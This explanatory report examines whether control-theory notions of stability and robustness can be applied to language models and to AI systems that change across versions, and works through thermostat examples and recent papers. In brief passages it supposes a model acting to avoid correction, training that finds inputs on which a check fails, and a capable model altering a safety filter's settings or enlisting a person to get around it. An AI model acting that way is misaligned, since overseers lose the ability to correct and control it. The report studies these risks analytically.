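# Can Control-Theory Measures of Stability and Robustness Be Applied to AI Systems That Change as They Become More Capable?

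## What do stability and robustness mean in control theory?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a system near a desired state by measuring and correcting it. In 1788 James Watt fitted his steam engine with a governor, a device that mills already used, to keep the engine's speed steady. By 1868, when James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of governors, England had more than 75,000 of them, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois. Maxwell tied the stability of a governor to a condition on the roots of an equation, and engineers still use such conditions for aircraft, amplifiers and chemical plants.

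Researchers now apply the same ideas to AI systems, especially language models, which generate text one fragment at a time. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training from human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system, people's judgements are the signal and the learning algorithm is the controller. How useful this description is depends on what the terms mean in control theory.

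### The parts of a loop

In a house with a thermostat, the house is the plant, control theory's word for whatever system someone wants to regulate. A thermometer is the sensor, which measures the plant's state, and a heat pump is the actuator, which changes it. The set point is the temperature the owner chooses, and the error is the difference between the set point and the thermometer's reading. The controller is the circuit that calculates this error and uses it to compute how hard the heat pump should run.

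A thermostat and heater form a feedback loop because each correction changes the next temperature reading, which determines the next correction. Open doors, cold weather and a roomful of guests all affect the temperature. Engineers call these disturbances, and the thermostat works without predicting them because it corrects whatever error they cause. A heater on a timer has no feedback loop, so it delivers the same heat on a mild night as on a freezing one.

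An equilibrium is a state in which a system remains if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if small deviations from it stay small, and asymptotically stable if they also shrink to zero. A ball nudged from the bottom of a frictionless bowl rolls back and forth forever but stays near the bottom, so the bottom is a stable equilibrium. Friction would bring the ball to rest there, making the equilibrium asymptotically stable. Bechhoefer (2005) points out in *Feedback for physicists* that a system can be stable against tiny disturbances and unstable against large ones. For example, a hard enough push sends the ball over the rim.

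### One loop, with and without delay

Suppose the thermostat checks the room every ten minutes, and between checks the heat pump removes a fixed fraction *a* of the error. Write e(t) for the error at check t, in degrees too cold. Then

e(t+1) = e(t) − a·e(t) = (1 − a)·e(t).

The number *a* is the gain, or how strongly the loop responds to an error. After t checks the error is (1 − a)^t times its starting value. The error shrinks to zero exactly when 1 − a lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is asymptotically stable for *a* between 0 and 2. Up to a gain of 1 the error fades smoothly. Between 1 and 2 every correction overshoots, and the room alternates between too cold and too warm by shrinking amounts. Bechhoefer discusses the same equation and advises designers to avoid gains between 1 and 2, because the actuator swings between large positive and negative values as the loop settles.

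A stability margin is how much the gain or delay of a stable loop can grow before the loop becomes unstable. Bechhoefer defines the gain margin as the factor by which the gain must rise to produce instability, and suggests at least 2 as a rule of thumb. At a = 0.5, the thermostat's gain could quadruple before reaching the stability limit of 2, so its gain margin is 4.

Now let the thermometer report late, so that each correction responds to the error one check ago:

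e(t+1) = e(t) − a·e(t−1).

We can find the new ceiling by trying a solution in which the error is multiplied by some number *z* at every check. Substituting it gives *z*² − *z* + *a* = 0. The product of the two roots is *a*, and for any gain above one quarter the roots are a complex pair of equal size, so each has size √*a*. The error then oscillates, and the oscillation grows if √*a* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The loop is therefore asymptotically stable only for *a* between 0 and 1. The setting of 0.5 could previously quadruple before reaching the ceiling, but now it can only double.

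The table shows both loops starting with a room that is 4 degrees too cold. For the delayed loop, the room was also 4 degrees too cold at the previous check.

| Gain a | Error at successive checks, no delay | Error at successive checks, one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4 |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 4, −2, −8, −5, 7, 14.5 |
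| 2 | 4, −4, 4, −4, 4, −4 | 4, −4, −12, −4, 20, 28 |

A gain of 1 removes the error in a single check when the reading is fresh, but produces an endless cycle when the reading is one step old. A gain of 1.5 is wasteful but stable with a fresh reading, and unstable with the delay. At a gain of 0.5, both loops settle, but the delayed one is slower. Its error shrinks by a factor of about 0.71 per check on average, compared with 0.5 without delay. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) analyzes the same case, with a gain of 0.5, in a model of agents that check one another's claims. It also gives a formula for longer delays, which shows that the largest stable gain keeps falling as the delay grows.

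Delays of this sort are hard to eliminate by design. Bechhoefer gives the example of a metal bar with a heater at one end and a thermometer some distance along it. Heat takes time to travel between them, which limits the usable gain. Moving the thermometer towards the heater allows a higher gain, but the thermometer should also be near the part whose temperature matters, which may be far from the heater.

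### Proving stability

The table covers only a few starting points and gains. To prove that a loop settles from every starting point, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. For the thermostat without delay, the squared error works. Each check multiplies it by (1 − a)², which is below 1 exactly when the gain a is between 0 and 2.

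In the delayed loop the squared error fails as a Lyapunov function. At a gain of 0.5 it climbs from 0 to 1 between the third and fourth entries of the table, although the loop is stable. A quantity that does work is

V(t) = e(t)² − e(t)·e(t−1) + a·e(t−1)².

Substituting the delayed equation into this expression gives V(t+1) = *a* V(t), so V halves at every check when *a* is 0.5. (For gains above one quarter, V is positive unless both errors are zero.) Finding a Lyapunov function requires knowing what the system's state is. In the delayed loop, the state is a pair of numbers, the latest error and the previous one, because the next error depends on both. Someone who tracked only the latest reading would have no proof of stability and might mistake the loop for an unstable one.

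Now suppose an open window cools the room by half a degree between checks. With fresh readings and a gain of 0.5, the room settles at 1 degree too cold, where the correction offsets the loss. The loop is still stable, but around the wrong temperature. Itkin notes that a stable loop of agents can likewise settle at a belief some distance from the truth if some members keep pulling it away.

The property that covers steady pushes like the window is input-to-state stability. In words, bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, and the influence of the starting point fades. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, writes it as a bound,

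|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖),

where x is the deviation from equilibrium and ‖u‖ is the largest disturbance so far. The term β shrinks to zero as time passes, and γ is zero for no disturbance and grows with its size. For the undelayed thermostat at a gain of 0.5 the bound is concrete: the error never exceeds 0.5^t times the starting error plus twice the largest disturbance.

Asymptotic stability implies input-to-state stability in a linear loop like this one, but not always in a nonlinear system. One of Sontag's examples is dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u. When u is zero, x returns to zero from any starting point. But the restoring term can never exceed π/2, about 1.57, so a constant input of u = 2 makes x grow without limit. A corrector with limited strength can therefore pass every test without disturbances and still fail under a persistent disturbance.

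Engineers who want to put a language model in charge of a physical controller have used input-to-state stability. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance to a conventional control loop beneath it. If that loop is input-to-state stable and large mistakes are rare enough, the whole system's error should stay within a bound. They present this as a design template, not a theorem. The stability comes from the conventional loop, since in their view language models have no stability properties of their own.

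### Two meanings of robustness

All of these calculations assumed that the plant's equation was known. In control theory, robustness is a guarantee that a property such as stability holds for every system in a stated set of possible plants. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* describe design methods in which the engineer first specifies this set and the method then produces controllers that work for every plant in it.

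If the thermostat again has a gain of 0.5, and the installer knows only that the heat pump's response is between half and three times its rated value, the effective gain could be anywhere between 0.25 and 1.5. With fresh readings, the loop is stable for every heat pump in that range, so the controller is robust over the whole set. With readings one step old, the loop is unstable for any heat pump at twice its rating or more, so the controller is no longer robust over the whole set. A gain margin of 4 is a small robustness guarantee. It covers only plants that differ from the original in the strength of their response and nothing else, so it does not cover a plant with an extra delay.

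In machine learning, "robustness" usually means adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs chosen to make it fail, such as prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training. The model stays fixed while the inputs vary, whereas control engineers let the plant itself vary. The evidence also differs, because researchers typically attack a model and count the failures, and a better attack can later overturn the result. *Out of Control* (2025) argues more broadly that many AI safety methods lack formal guarantees and robustness to worst cases. Even resistance to every known attack would not establish how a model's successor will behave.

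"AI control", a name for safeguards against models that their developers do not trust, is a different subject.

### When the plant is a model that changes

A thermostat regulates a house's temperature without changing the house itself. In AI, the plant (the system being controlled) is less fixed. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) contrasts a pendulum, whose length is fixed or set from outside, with a learning model, which changes its own parameters through training. Developers also replace one model with a more capable one while keeping the surrounding checks in place.

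A capability regime is a range of model ability within which one description of the system's behaviour holds. For the thermostat, that description would be the equation, its gain and its delay. Two models with very different test scores can belong to the same regime if one equation fits both with similar parameter values. But a modest improvement can end a regime if, for example, corrections that used to help start to do harm.

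Some evidence suggests that such numbers shift with ability. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, fixed their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model from DeepSeek. The paper suggests this is because stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, and their remaining mistakes are harder to fix. These are old models from three developers and differ in much besides ability, so the result is a reason to check for such shifts but doesn't establish a general rule. Still, anyone who assumed the stronger model would match the weaker models' rate would have overestimated how often it fixed its errors.

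A loop metric is any number that summarises a feedback loop, such as a margin or a decay rate. Using one to predict how a future AI system will behave assumes that the mathematics is correct, that it describes the measured system, and that it will still describe that system's successor. For the thermostat, algebra proves the ceiling of 2, but only readings from the house can show that the house follows the equation. Neither the algebra nor those readings can show what will happen after the owner installs a new heat pump.

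### Where researchers apply these measures to AI

Control measures appear in four places in AI research, and the plant is different in each.

Stability can be studied inside a model's own computation. Farid describes how a language model repeats an operation across its layers, its training steps and the fragments of text it generates. Researchers ask how a small disturbance spreads through these repetitions. They use the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function can magnify the difference between two inputs, and the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. Across the layers there is no set point and no separate controller, so these numbers describe how sensitive the computation is to disturbances more than how it corrects them.

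Self-correction, where an agent reviews and revises its own answer, is closer to the thermostat. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats the model that writes the answer as the plant, its errors as the disturbance and the prompt asking for a correction as the control input. Two rates summarise such a loop. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses both rates and reports that Liu and Meng independently built the same pair into a model of repeated revision, in which an answer moves between two states, right and wrong.

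Groups of agents that check one another form a third kind of loop. In Itkin's model, agents adjust their beliefs towards those of their neighbours while verification pulls them towards the truth. A verifier has to read a claim and look up evidence before it replies, so a false claim can spread in the meantime. The delayed thermostat is this model's simplest case.

The longest loop runs across model generations, where each model helps to produce the next. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves), identifies the parts of this loop. The sensors are safety evaluations and tools for inspecting a model's internals, and the actuators are retraining and direct edits to the model. The set point would be a mathematical definition of the behaviour developers want, which the essay lists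 among its unanswered questions. Delay is the time between a drift in the model's values and the response to it. The essay suggests removing the delay by pausing after each round of improvement until the checks are complete.

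## Which assumptions behind a stability guarantee can fail for large learned models?

A stability proof shows that errors stay small if certain assumptions hold. The thermostat met its assumptions so easily that nobody would think to check them, but a large learned model can violate every one. For the thermostat, the difference between two temperatures can be measured in degrees, the owner picks the target, and there is a limit to how strongly the heat pump responds. The house stays the same while the loop runs, the weather does not depend on the thermostat, and heating always makes a room warmer.

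### A state with a meaningful distance

A Lyapunov function shrinks as a system approaches equilibrium, so a proof that uses one needs a measure of how far apart two states are. For a room's temperature, one number is enough. The state of a language-model agent includes all the text in its context, its stored notes and the results its tools have returned, and there is no agreed distance between two such states. Counting the words that differ is a poor measure, because "transfer the money" and "do not transfer the money" differ by only two words but have opposite meanings, while two paraphrases of the same instruction may have no words in common. Du and Chan raise this problem for agents that exchange sentences. Engineers' methods for handling rounding error in numbers also can't be applied directly to sentences, because nobody has defined rounding error for a sentence.

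Researchers usually measure the distance between texts by converting them into vectors, or lists of numbers, and comparing those. A proof that the vectors converge does not show that the meanings converge too. That depends on whether nearby vectors always lead to similar consequences, which only experiments can establish.

Text also changes in jumps, because a language model must choose one token (a fragment of text) at a time, even though its scores for the possible tokens can vary smoothly. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier cannot have a Lipschitz constant if its answer ever changes, because the answer jumps at the boundary between two classes. They therefore apply the constant to the scores. If the top score leads the runner-up by m, and the scores have Lipschitz constant L, then no change to the input smaller than m/(L√2) can alter the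 choice. The formula assumes Euclidean distance, so it is useful only if that distance is a meaningful measure of how much two inputs differ.

### A known target

A Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, so building one requires knowing where the equilibrium is. Nobody can specify "a helpful and honest answer" as precisely as a temperature of 20 degrees or the tests that a program must pass.

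A proof can still establish consistency without a target. Brau and colleagues stress that their certificates show that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about one image, the certificate guarantees that the model will also be wrong about every sufficiently similar image. Certifying correctness would require access to the right answer while the model runs, and they write that "no current paradigm comes close".

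### A bound on the model's error

Du and Chan's design template depends on a known target more than it first appears to. The language model chooses the conventional controller's settings every few seconds or minutes, and they write its choice as

θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. They assume that the probability of an error larger than ε is at most some known β(ε), and that an error in the settings changes the controller's output by at most a fixed multiple of its size. If the controller's own loop is input-to-state stable, the bound on the final error grows with the model's error and with the time between calls to the model.

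Suppose a language model reads a household's messages and picks the thermostat's set point. Let e be the room's deviation from the ideal temperature and δ the deviation of the chosen set point. At a gain of 0.5,

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + 0.5·δ(t), and so |e(t)| ≤ 0.5^t·|e(0)| + max|δ|.

In the long run, the room's temperature error is no larger than the model's worst error. If the model is always within 1 degree of the ideal, the room ends up within 1 degree too. But if the model sends a Fahrenheit setpoint of 68 to a thermostat that uses Celsius, the thermostat will drive the room toward 68 degrees Celsius, and its loop will still be stable. The algebra only converts a bound on the model's error into a bound on the room's error. The model's error δ is its distance from the ideal temperature θ*, so bounding δ requires knowing θ*.

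Du and Chan call this the most important open theoretical problem in their field. An engineer cannot read the error rate from the model's own confidence, because language models stay confident when they are wrong. A second model could check the first, but then the engineer needs a bound on the checker's errors. Formal verification would solve the problem, but Brau and colleagues note that complete verification, which either proves that an output is robust at a given input or finds a counterexample, is NP-complete even for common simple networks. In the worst case, the running time of every known method explodes with network size.

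The most promising candidate may be conformal prediction, which uses past cases to calibrate how often a planner's set of options will contain a correct one, and lets the planner ask for help when it is unsure. It guarantees only that frequency, and only if future cases resemble the past ones. Even if the chance of a large error is just 1 in 1,000 per call, a thermostat that calls the model once a minute will average more than one large error a day. The room will recover from such an error, but a drone flying near a wall might crash.

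### Bounded gain

The template also requires a limit on how much the loop can amplify an error. Without one, a tiny mistake in the settings could produce an enormous command. If the model is part of the loop, its amplification must be limited too. A simple way to prove stability is to show that an error shrinks on each pass around the loop, which requires the product of the amplification factors around the loop to be less than one.

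Standard transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have no such ceiling. In their attention layers, each token's vector becomes a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, with weights that depend exponentially on the products between them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. A token at zero weights all tokens equally, so its output is their plain average. If the token moves slightly, the weights tilt to one side, and the average swings further when the other tokens are more spread out. For N tokens, the output changes at a rate of

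1/N + a·(variance of the tokens),

where *a* is a learned weight. Take *a* = 1 and three tokens at 0, s and −s. The rate is 1 when s is 1, about 67 when s is 10, and about 6,667 when s is 100. It has no upper limit.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the missing Lipschitz constant is not a significant limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. Kim and colleagues agree that bounded inputs restore a constant, but point out that its value then depends on the range of the inputs. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that, for bounded inputs, the constant also scales with the square root of the number of tokens. A context window a hundred times longer would therefore make the bound for each attention layer ten times looser, with no other change to the model.

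Another approach is to build the ceiling into the model. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, rescaled the attention operation, removed the usual normalization layers, and limited the size of the weight matrices after every training step. The table shows their results for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly.

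| Certified Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10^105 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound was 10^264. When the top score leads by 1, a bound of 10 guarantees that the model's choice stays the same for input changes of up to about 0.07. A bound of 10^264 guarantees this only for changes of up to about 10^−264, which is useless because changes that small are far below what the number formats in language models can represent.

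The bounds grow so large because they multiply from layer to layer. In the usual design, each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer with a bound of 1 can double the total, and twenty such layers can multiply it by about a million.

These figures are upper limits, and the models' real sensitivity may be far lower. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10^264 limit was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. This is encouraging about typical behaviour, but anyone proving stability still has to use the upper limit.

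Enforced bounds have worked better in other experiments. The same researchers trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on Shakespeare's text, keeping its bound below 2. It beat a published baseline, though they say the baseline may have been poorly tuned. They also compared two small image classifiers that both had 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,619. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified robustness for image models with more than a billion parameters, with results that keep improving as the models grow.

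Language models are hard to bound because they depend on attention, which *LipNeXt* notes "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control", and not because of their size alone. *BlockCert* (2025) could not prove a global bound of 1 for every block of a real transformer. It assumes this bound and certifies local bounds only for selected parts of TinyLlama, a small open language model.

### A plant that holds still

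A thermostat's proof covers one house. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, try to cover a system that changes itself. They consider an AI agent that tunes a physical controller while it runs, switches between controllers, calls tools, reorganises its own workflow and revises its goals. With all these changes frozen, they assume that errors die out at some rate γ. Each kind of change then uses up part of that rate, and the system is stable if some is left over:

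γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂.

Here ρ and η are upper limits on how fast the agent changes its parameters and its goals, and L₁ and L₂ measure how much those changes disturb the Lyapunov function. The total delay is τ, and β is the penalty per second of delay. The last two terms cover switches between controllers and between workflows. Each switch can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to ν, and T is the average time between switches.

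Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget and illustrate it with a simulated two-variable system that contains no language model. The system's γ is 0.609 per second. Slow adaptation subtracts 0.120 from this, a short delay subtracts 0.075, and a switch every four seconds subtracts 0.197. That leaves 0.217, and the system settled. With fast adaptation, a longer delay and a switch every 0.4 seconds, the deductions total 5.27, and the system diverged.

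An engineer would have to find these constants for a real agent. Finding L₁ requires a Lyapunov function for the agent and the plant together, and a limit on how fast the agent's parameters can change. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that checking such assumptions may be difficult for language models. They also leave out ambiguity in instructions, which is a large omission for agents that take instructions in words.

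They describe their condition as conservative, meaning that a system that meets it is stable, but one that misses it may be stable too. The theorem therefore doesn't support their claim that a negative balance is a "reliable leading indicator of instability". When they varied only the switching, the simulated system became unstable close to the predicted limit of one switch every 1.3 seconds. But the two simulations that combine every term in the budget are too far apart to test it near its limit.

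The full theorem is also flawed as written, because two of its requirements for the Lyapunov function can both hold only when the agent's parameters and goals are already zero. The first is that the function must be at least some positive multiple of the squared size of everything in the system, including the parameters and goals. The second is that the function must keep decaying towards zero while the parameters and goals are frozen. If they are frozen at any nonzero value, the first requirement keeps the function at or above a fixed positive number, but the second requires it to fall below that number.

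A simpler theorem in the same paper, which covers adaptation and controller switching, avoids this conflict by measuring only the plant's state. But it assumes that the plant has the same equilibrium for every parameter value the agent may choose, so the agent can change how quickly the system returns to its target but not the target itself. An agent that revises its own goals breaks this assumption. Ordinary training may also break it, because training can change what a model does as well as how reliably it does it.

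A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so it may stay constant enough between releases for these theorems to apply. A new release is a switch to a different system, and the theorems cover switches only within a family of systems that someone has already analyzed. They don't cover a successor model until someone has analyzed it as part of that family.

### Disturbances that do not depend on the controller

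Input-to-state stability takes the largest disturbance as given and derives the largest error from it. This is informative for a thermostat because a cold night is equally cold whatever the thermostat does. A language model's mistakes are different, since a wrong statement in an agent's context can make its next step worse. Suppose that each disturbance is k times the current error. At a gain of 0.5, the loop becomes

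e(t+1) = (0.5 + k)·e(t).

If k is 0.2, the error still shrinks, but by 30% per check instead of 50%. If k is 0.6, the error grows by 10% per check, however small it was at the start. The input-to-state inequality remains true, but it is now circular because it bounds the error in terms of a disturbance that depends on the error.

A worst-case limit on the size of disturbances covers deliberate attacks as well as natural disturbances such as weather, provided the attacker cannot exceed it. A limit on how often disturbances occur does not cover attacks, because an attacker who knows the controller can search for the rare inputs on which the model fails badly. A training process that rewards a model for passing a check can also find these inputs, without anyone intending it. An error rate of one in a thousand on ordinary requests is therefore of little use for predicting how often the model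 will fail on requests chosen to cause failures. A model that acted to avoid correction would be the extreme case of this problem.

### An actuator that pushes in a known direction

If an installer wires the heat pump backwards, every correction adds to the error, and e(t+1) = (1 + a)·e(t). The error grows at every positive gain, so turning the gain down only slows the growth.

Developers correct language models with prompts, retraining and activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push its output towards, for example, a more positive tone. According to Nosrati and colleagues, steering has no formal theory of reachability, which would specify the states an engineer can bring about with it. The effect of a vector depends on the local geometry of the model's internal representations, so one that works in one context may have little effect, or a different one, in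 another. Steering too strongly also makes the text less coherent.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) state exactly what control over the direction would require. They model a transformer's layers as steps in continuous time. A classifier scores the last token for toxicity, and a filter makes the smallest change to the first token's vector that keeps the score a set margin below the limit. The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows to infinity as the score approaches the margin.

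The adjustment can affect the last token only through the attention layers. The proof therefore requires surjectivity, which means that for any desired push on the last token, some push on the first token produces it. An earlier result shows that, at any given state, almost every choice of attention weights satisfies this condition. But the weights that fail can differ from one state to the next, so a trained model may still fail at some states. Singh and colleagues say that engineers must check the condition for each trained model, across the whole region of states where they want the guarantee. A developer who retrains or replaces the model has to check again.

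The proof also requires the classifier's score to respond to small changes in the last token. The filter's corrections must have no size limit, and the correction needed grows without bound near states where the first token loses its influence. Disturbances must enter only through the same channel as those corrections, and their maximum size must be known. For errors in the description of the layers, Singh and colleagues give a sketch but do not claim a theorem.

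Singh and colleagues ran their test on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest distance to the toxicity limit was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with an older type, and no run crossed the limit with either filter. But 1.3% of runs breached the margin. The theorem assumes continuous correction, and the researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that the gaps between updates caused the breaches. The new filter also used about 56 times as much control effort as the old one. When an adversary disturbed the input at a strength of 0.10, 42% of runs with the new filter breached the margin and 18% crossed the limit, compared with 55% that crossed it with the older filter. The researchers make no claim about deployed language models and leave even GPT-2, a 2019 model, to future work.

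### Putting the guarantee outside the model

Each of these difficulties arises because the proof has to describe the learned model, but some proofs don't need to. Suppose the thermostat replaces any set point outside the range from 16 to 24 degrees with the nearest allowed value, so 68 becomes 24. If the ideal is 20, the error δ can never exceed 4, whatever set point the language model outputs. This supplies the missing bound with a line or two of code that anyone can check, and the bound stays the same when the household installs a more capable model.

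Du and Chan recommend more elaborate versions of this idea. One is the control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe region. For a drone near a wall, a filter might cap the approach speed, in metres per second, at half the distance in metres. The drone may then approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only at 0.5 from 1 metre away, and it never hits the wall. The proof is about the drone and the wall, so it holds no matter what proposes the speed. In a system called SwarmGPT, a language model writes flight paths for a group of drones, and an optimization program corrects them before the drones move. Du and Chan call this the only multi-agent design in their survey with "a real safety guarantee today".

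Conservative conditions reduce performance much less in a filter that slows a drone than inside a transformer. If the filter acts slightly too early, the drone loses a little time, but Newhouse and colleagues' transformer lost almost half of its accuracy under a conservative bound.

The filter's safety proof assumes that the filter has an accurate description of the drone, working sensors and a correct definition of the safe region, and that every command passes through it. A more capable model may be able to act in ways the proof does not cover, such as changing the filter's settings or asking a person to do something.

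Harmful text is harder to handle because nobody has a formula for measuring harm as they do for the distance to a wall. The filter has to rely on a learned classifier, so the question of who can bound a model's error applies to the classifier too. Singh and colleagues solve a small part of this problem. Their method needs a smooth classifier, and they show that if a smooth substitute stays within some distance η of the real one, the safety margin shrinks by only η. Neither they nor Du and Chan give a similar bound for the gap between a classifier's score and actual harm.

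## What do sensitivity measurements inside language models show?

A worst-case bound on a transformer can be too loose to be useful, so several research groups have measured how much real models magnify small disturbances. Their main tool is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. If two rooms have thermostats with a gain of 0.5 and no delay, the difference between the rooms' temperatures halves at every check, so the exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69 per check. A positive exponent means small differences grow.

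### Estimating an exponent

For a language model, a researcher first runs a prompt and records the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researcher then nudges this state slightly and runs the later layers again. If the nudge has size δ₀ and the two runs differ by δ_K after K layers, the exponent is

Λ = (1/K) · ln(δ_K / δ₀).

If a nudge of 0.001 grows to 0.02 over six layers, it has grown 20-fold. The exponent is (ln 20)/6, or about 0.5 per layer, which means that each layer multiplies the nudge by about 1.65 on average.

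The direction of a change matters too, because a layer can stretch changes in some directions and shrink them in others. Researchers find the direction that is stretched most by using the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer responds to very small changes. Its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch such a change.

The textbook definition of a Lyapunov exponent requires infinitely many steps and an infinitely small nudge. A network has a fixed number of layers, and computers round off very small differences, so researchers can only measure a finite-time exponent, which applies to a particular number of steps.

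Those steps can be layers, training steps or generated tokens, and Farid treats these as three separate kinds of time. Across layers, the weights stay fixed and the researcher slightly changes a hidden state. Across training, the researcher changes the starting weights or the order of the data and compares two training runs. Across generated tokens, the researcher slightly changes the prompt and compares two texts. Researchers can't infer the exponent per token or per training step from an exponent of 0.5 per layer.

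### Two small models during training

Farid measured exponents across the layers of two Pythia models at several points in training. Pythia is a family of open models with published copies saved during training. The two models have 70 million and 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the measurements used eight prompts with contexts of 16 tokens. In the table, alignment would be 1 if the direction each layer stretches most came out along the direction the next layer stretches most.

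| Model | Exponent of single layers, start → end | Exponent per layer of the whole network, start → end | Alignment, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.67 → 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 0.59 → 2.17 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

The single-layer figures exclude growth in the hidden state, while the whole-network figures include it. By the end of training, a typical layer could stretch a small change about tenfold relative to the hidden state, up from about twofold. But the layers increasingly stretched different directions, so the stretch across the whole network grew much less than it would have if those directions had lined up. The total stretch, calculated from the exponent and the number of layers, rose from about 200-fold to about 1,000-fold in both models. If the worst directions of all the layers had lined up, the final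 figures would have been around 10^8 for the smaller model and over 10^13 for the larger one. The same gap between worst-case bounds and actual behaviour makes Lipschitz bounds so loose.

An exponent measured in one model can also easily mislead when applied to another. The larger of the two models has twice as many layers and about half the exponent per layer. Applying the smaller model's 1.1 per layer to the larger model's 12 layers would predict a total stretch of about 540,000, roughly 500 times too high. The total stretch was similar in both models, but two models are too few to show that it would be similar in others.

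### The size of the nudge

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, nudged the inputs of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and found three regimes that depended on the size of the nudge. Rounding erased the smallest nudges, so the output stayed exactly the same. Slightly larger nudges triggered rounding errors that outweighed the effect of the nudge. The output reflected the change in the input only when the nudges were larger still.

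To see how much rounding can distort an exponent, suppose a 32-layer network actually magnifies a nudge 600-fold and rounding adds an error of 0.00001 to the output.

| Size of nudge | Measured magnification | Exponent per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 600 | 0.20 |
| 10^−7 | 700 | 0.20 |
| 10^−9 | 10,600 | 0.29 |
| 10^−11 (rounded away at the input) | 0 | no finite value |

The real measurements followed this pattern. In Llama, the true magnification ranged from about 615 in the most sensitive direction to almost zero in the least. Nudges of 0.1 grew most along the most sensitive directions, as the Jacobian predicts. Nudges of 10^−10 grew by similar, very large factors in all of the tested directions. When Islam and colleagues increased the nudge in tiny steps, the median step did not change the output, but the average ratio of output change to input change was between 260,000 and 8.8 million.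 These averages are so large because rare, small jumps in the output are divided by extremely small steps.

Averaging can still recover the underlying sensitivity. A single estimate for the most sensitive direction was above 900, but averaging 100 runs with a little added noise brought it close to the true value of 615. Changing the number format moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them. An exponent measured with a very small nudge therefore depends on the computer's arithmetic as well as the model, and could change if a developer served the same model in a different format.

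In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, using 16-bit arithmetic. Above a floor set by rounding, the change in the middle layers grew in proportion to the nudge (the fitted power was 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 means exact proportion). Below the floor, the change stayed the same however small the nudge was. Dividing a constant rounding error by a shrinking nudge gives an ever larger ratio, so this result agrees with the rounding study better than the two papers' language suggests. Islam and colleagues call the range below the floor chaotic, while Jaca and colleagues treat it as noise and try to stay above it.

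### Which layers amplify most

Studies disagree more seriously about where in the network disturbances grow. In Jaca and colleagues' model, a disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. They found the same pattern in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reported roughly the opposite for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, in which early layers mostly damped disturbances and deep layers amplified them.

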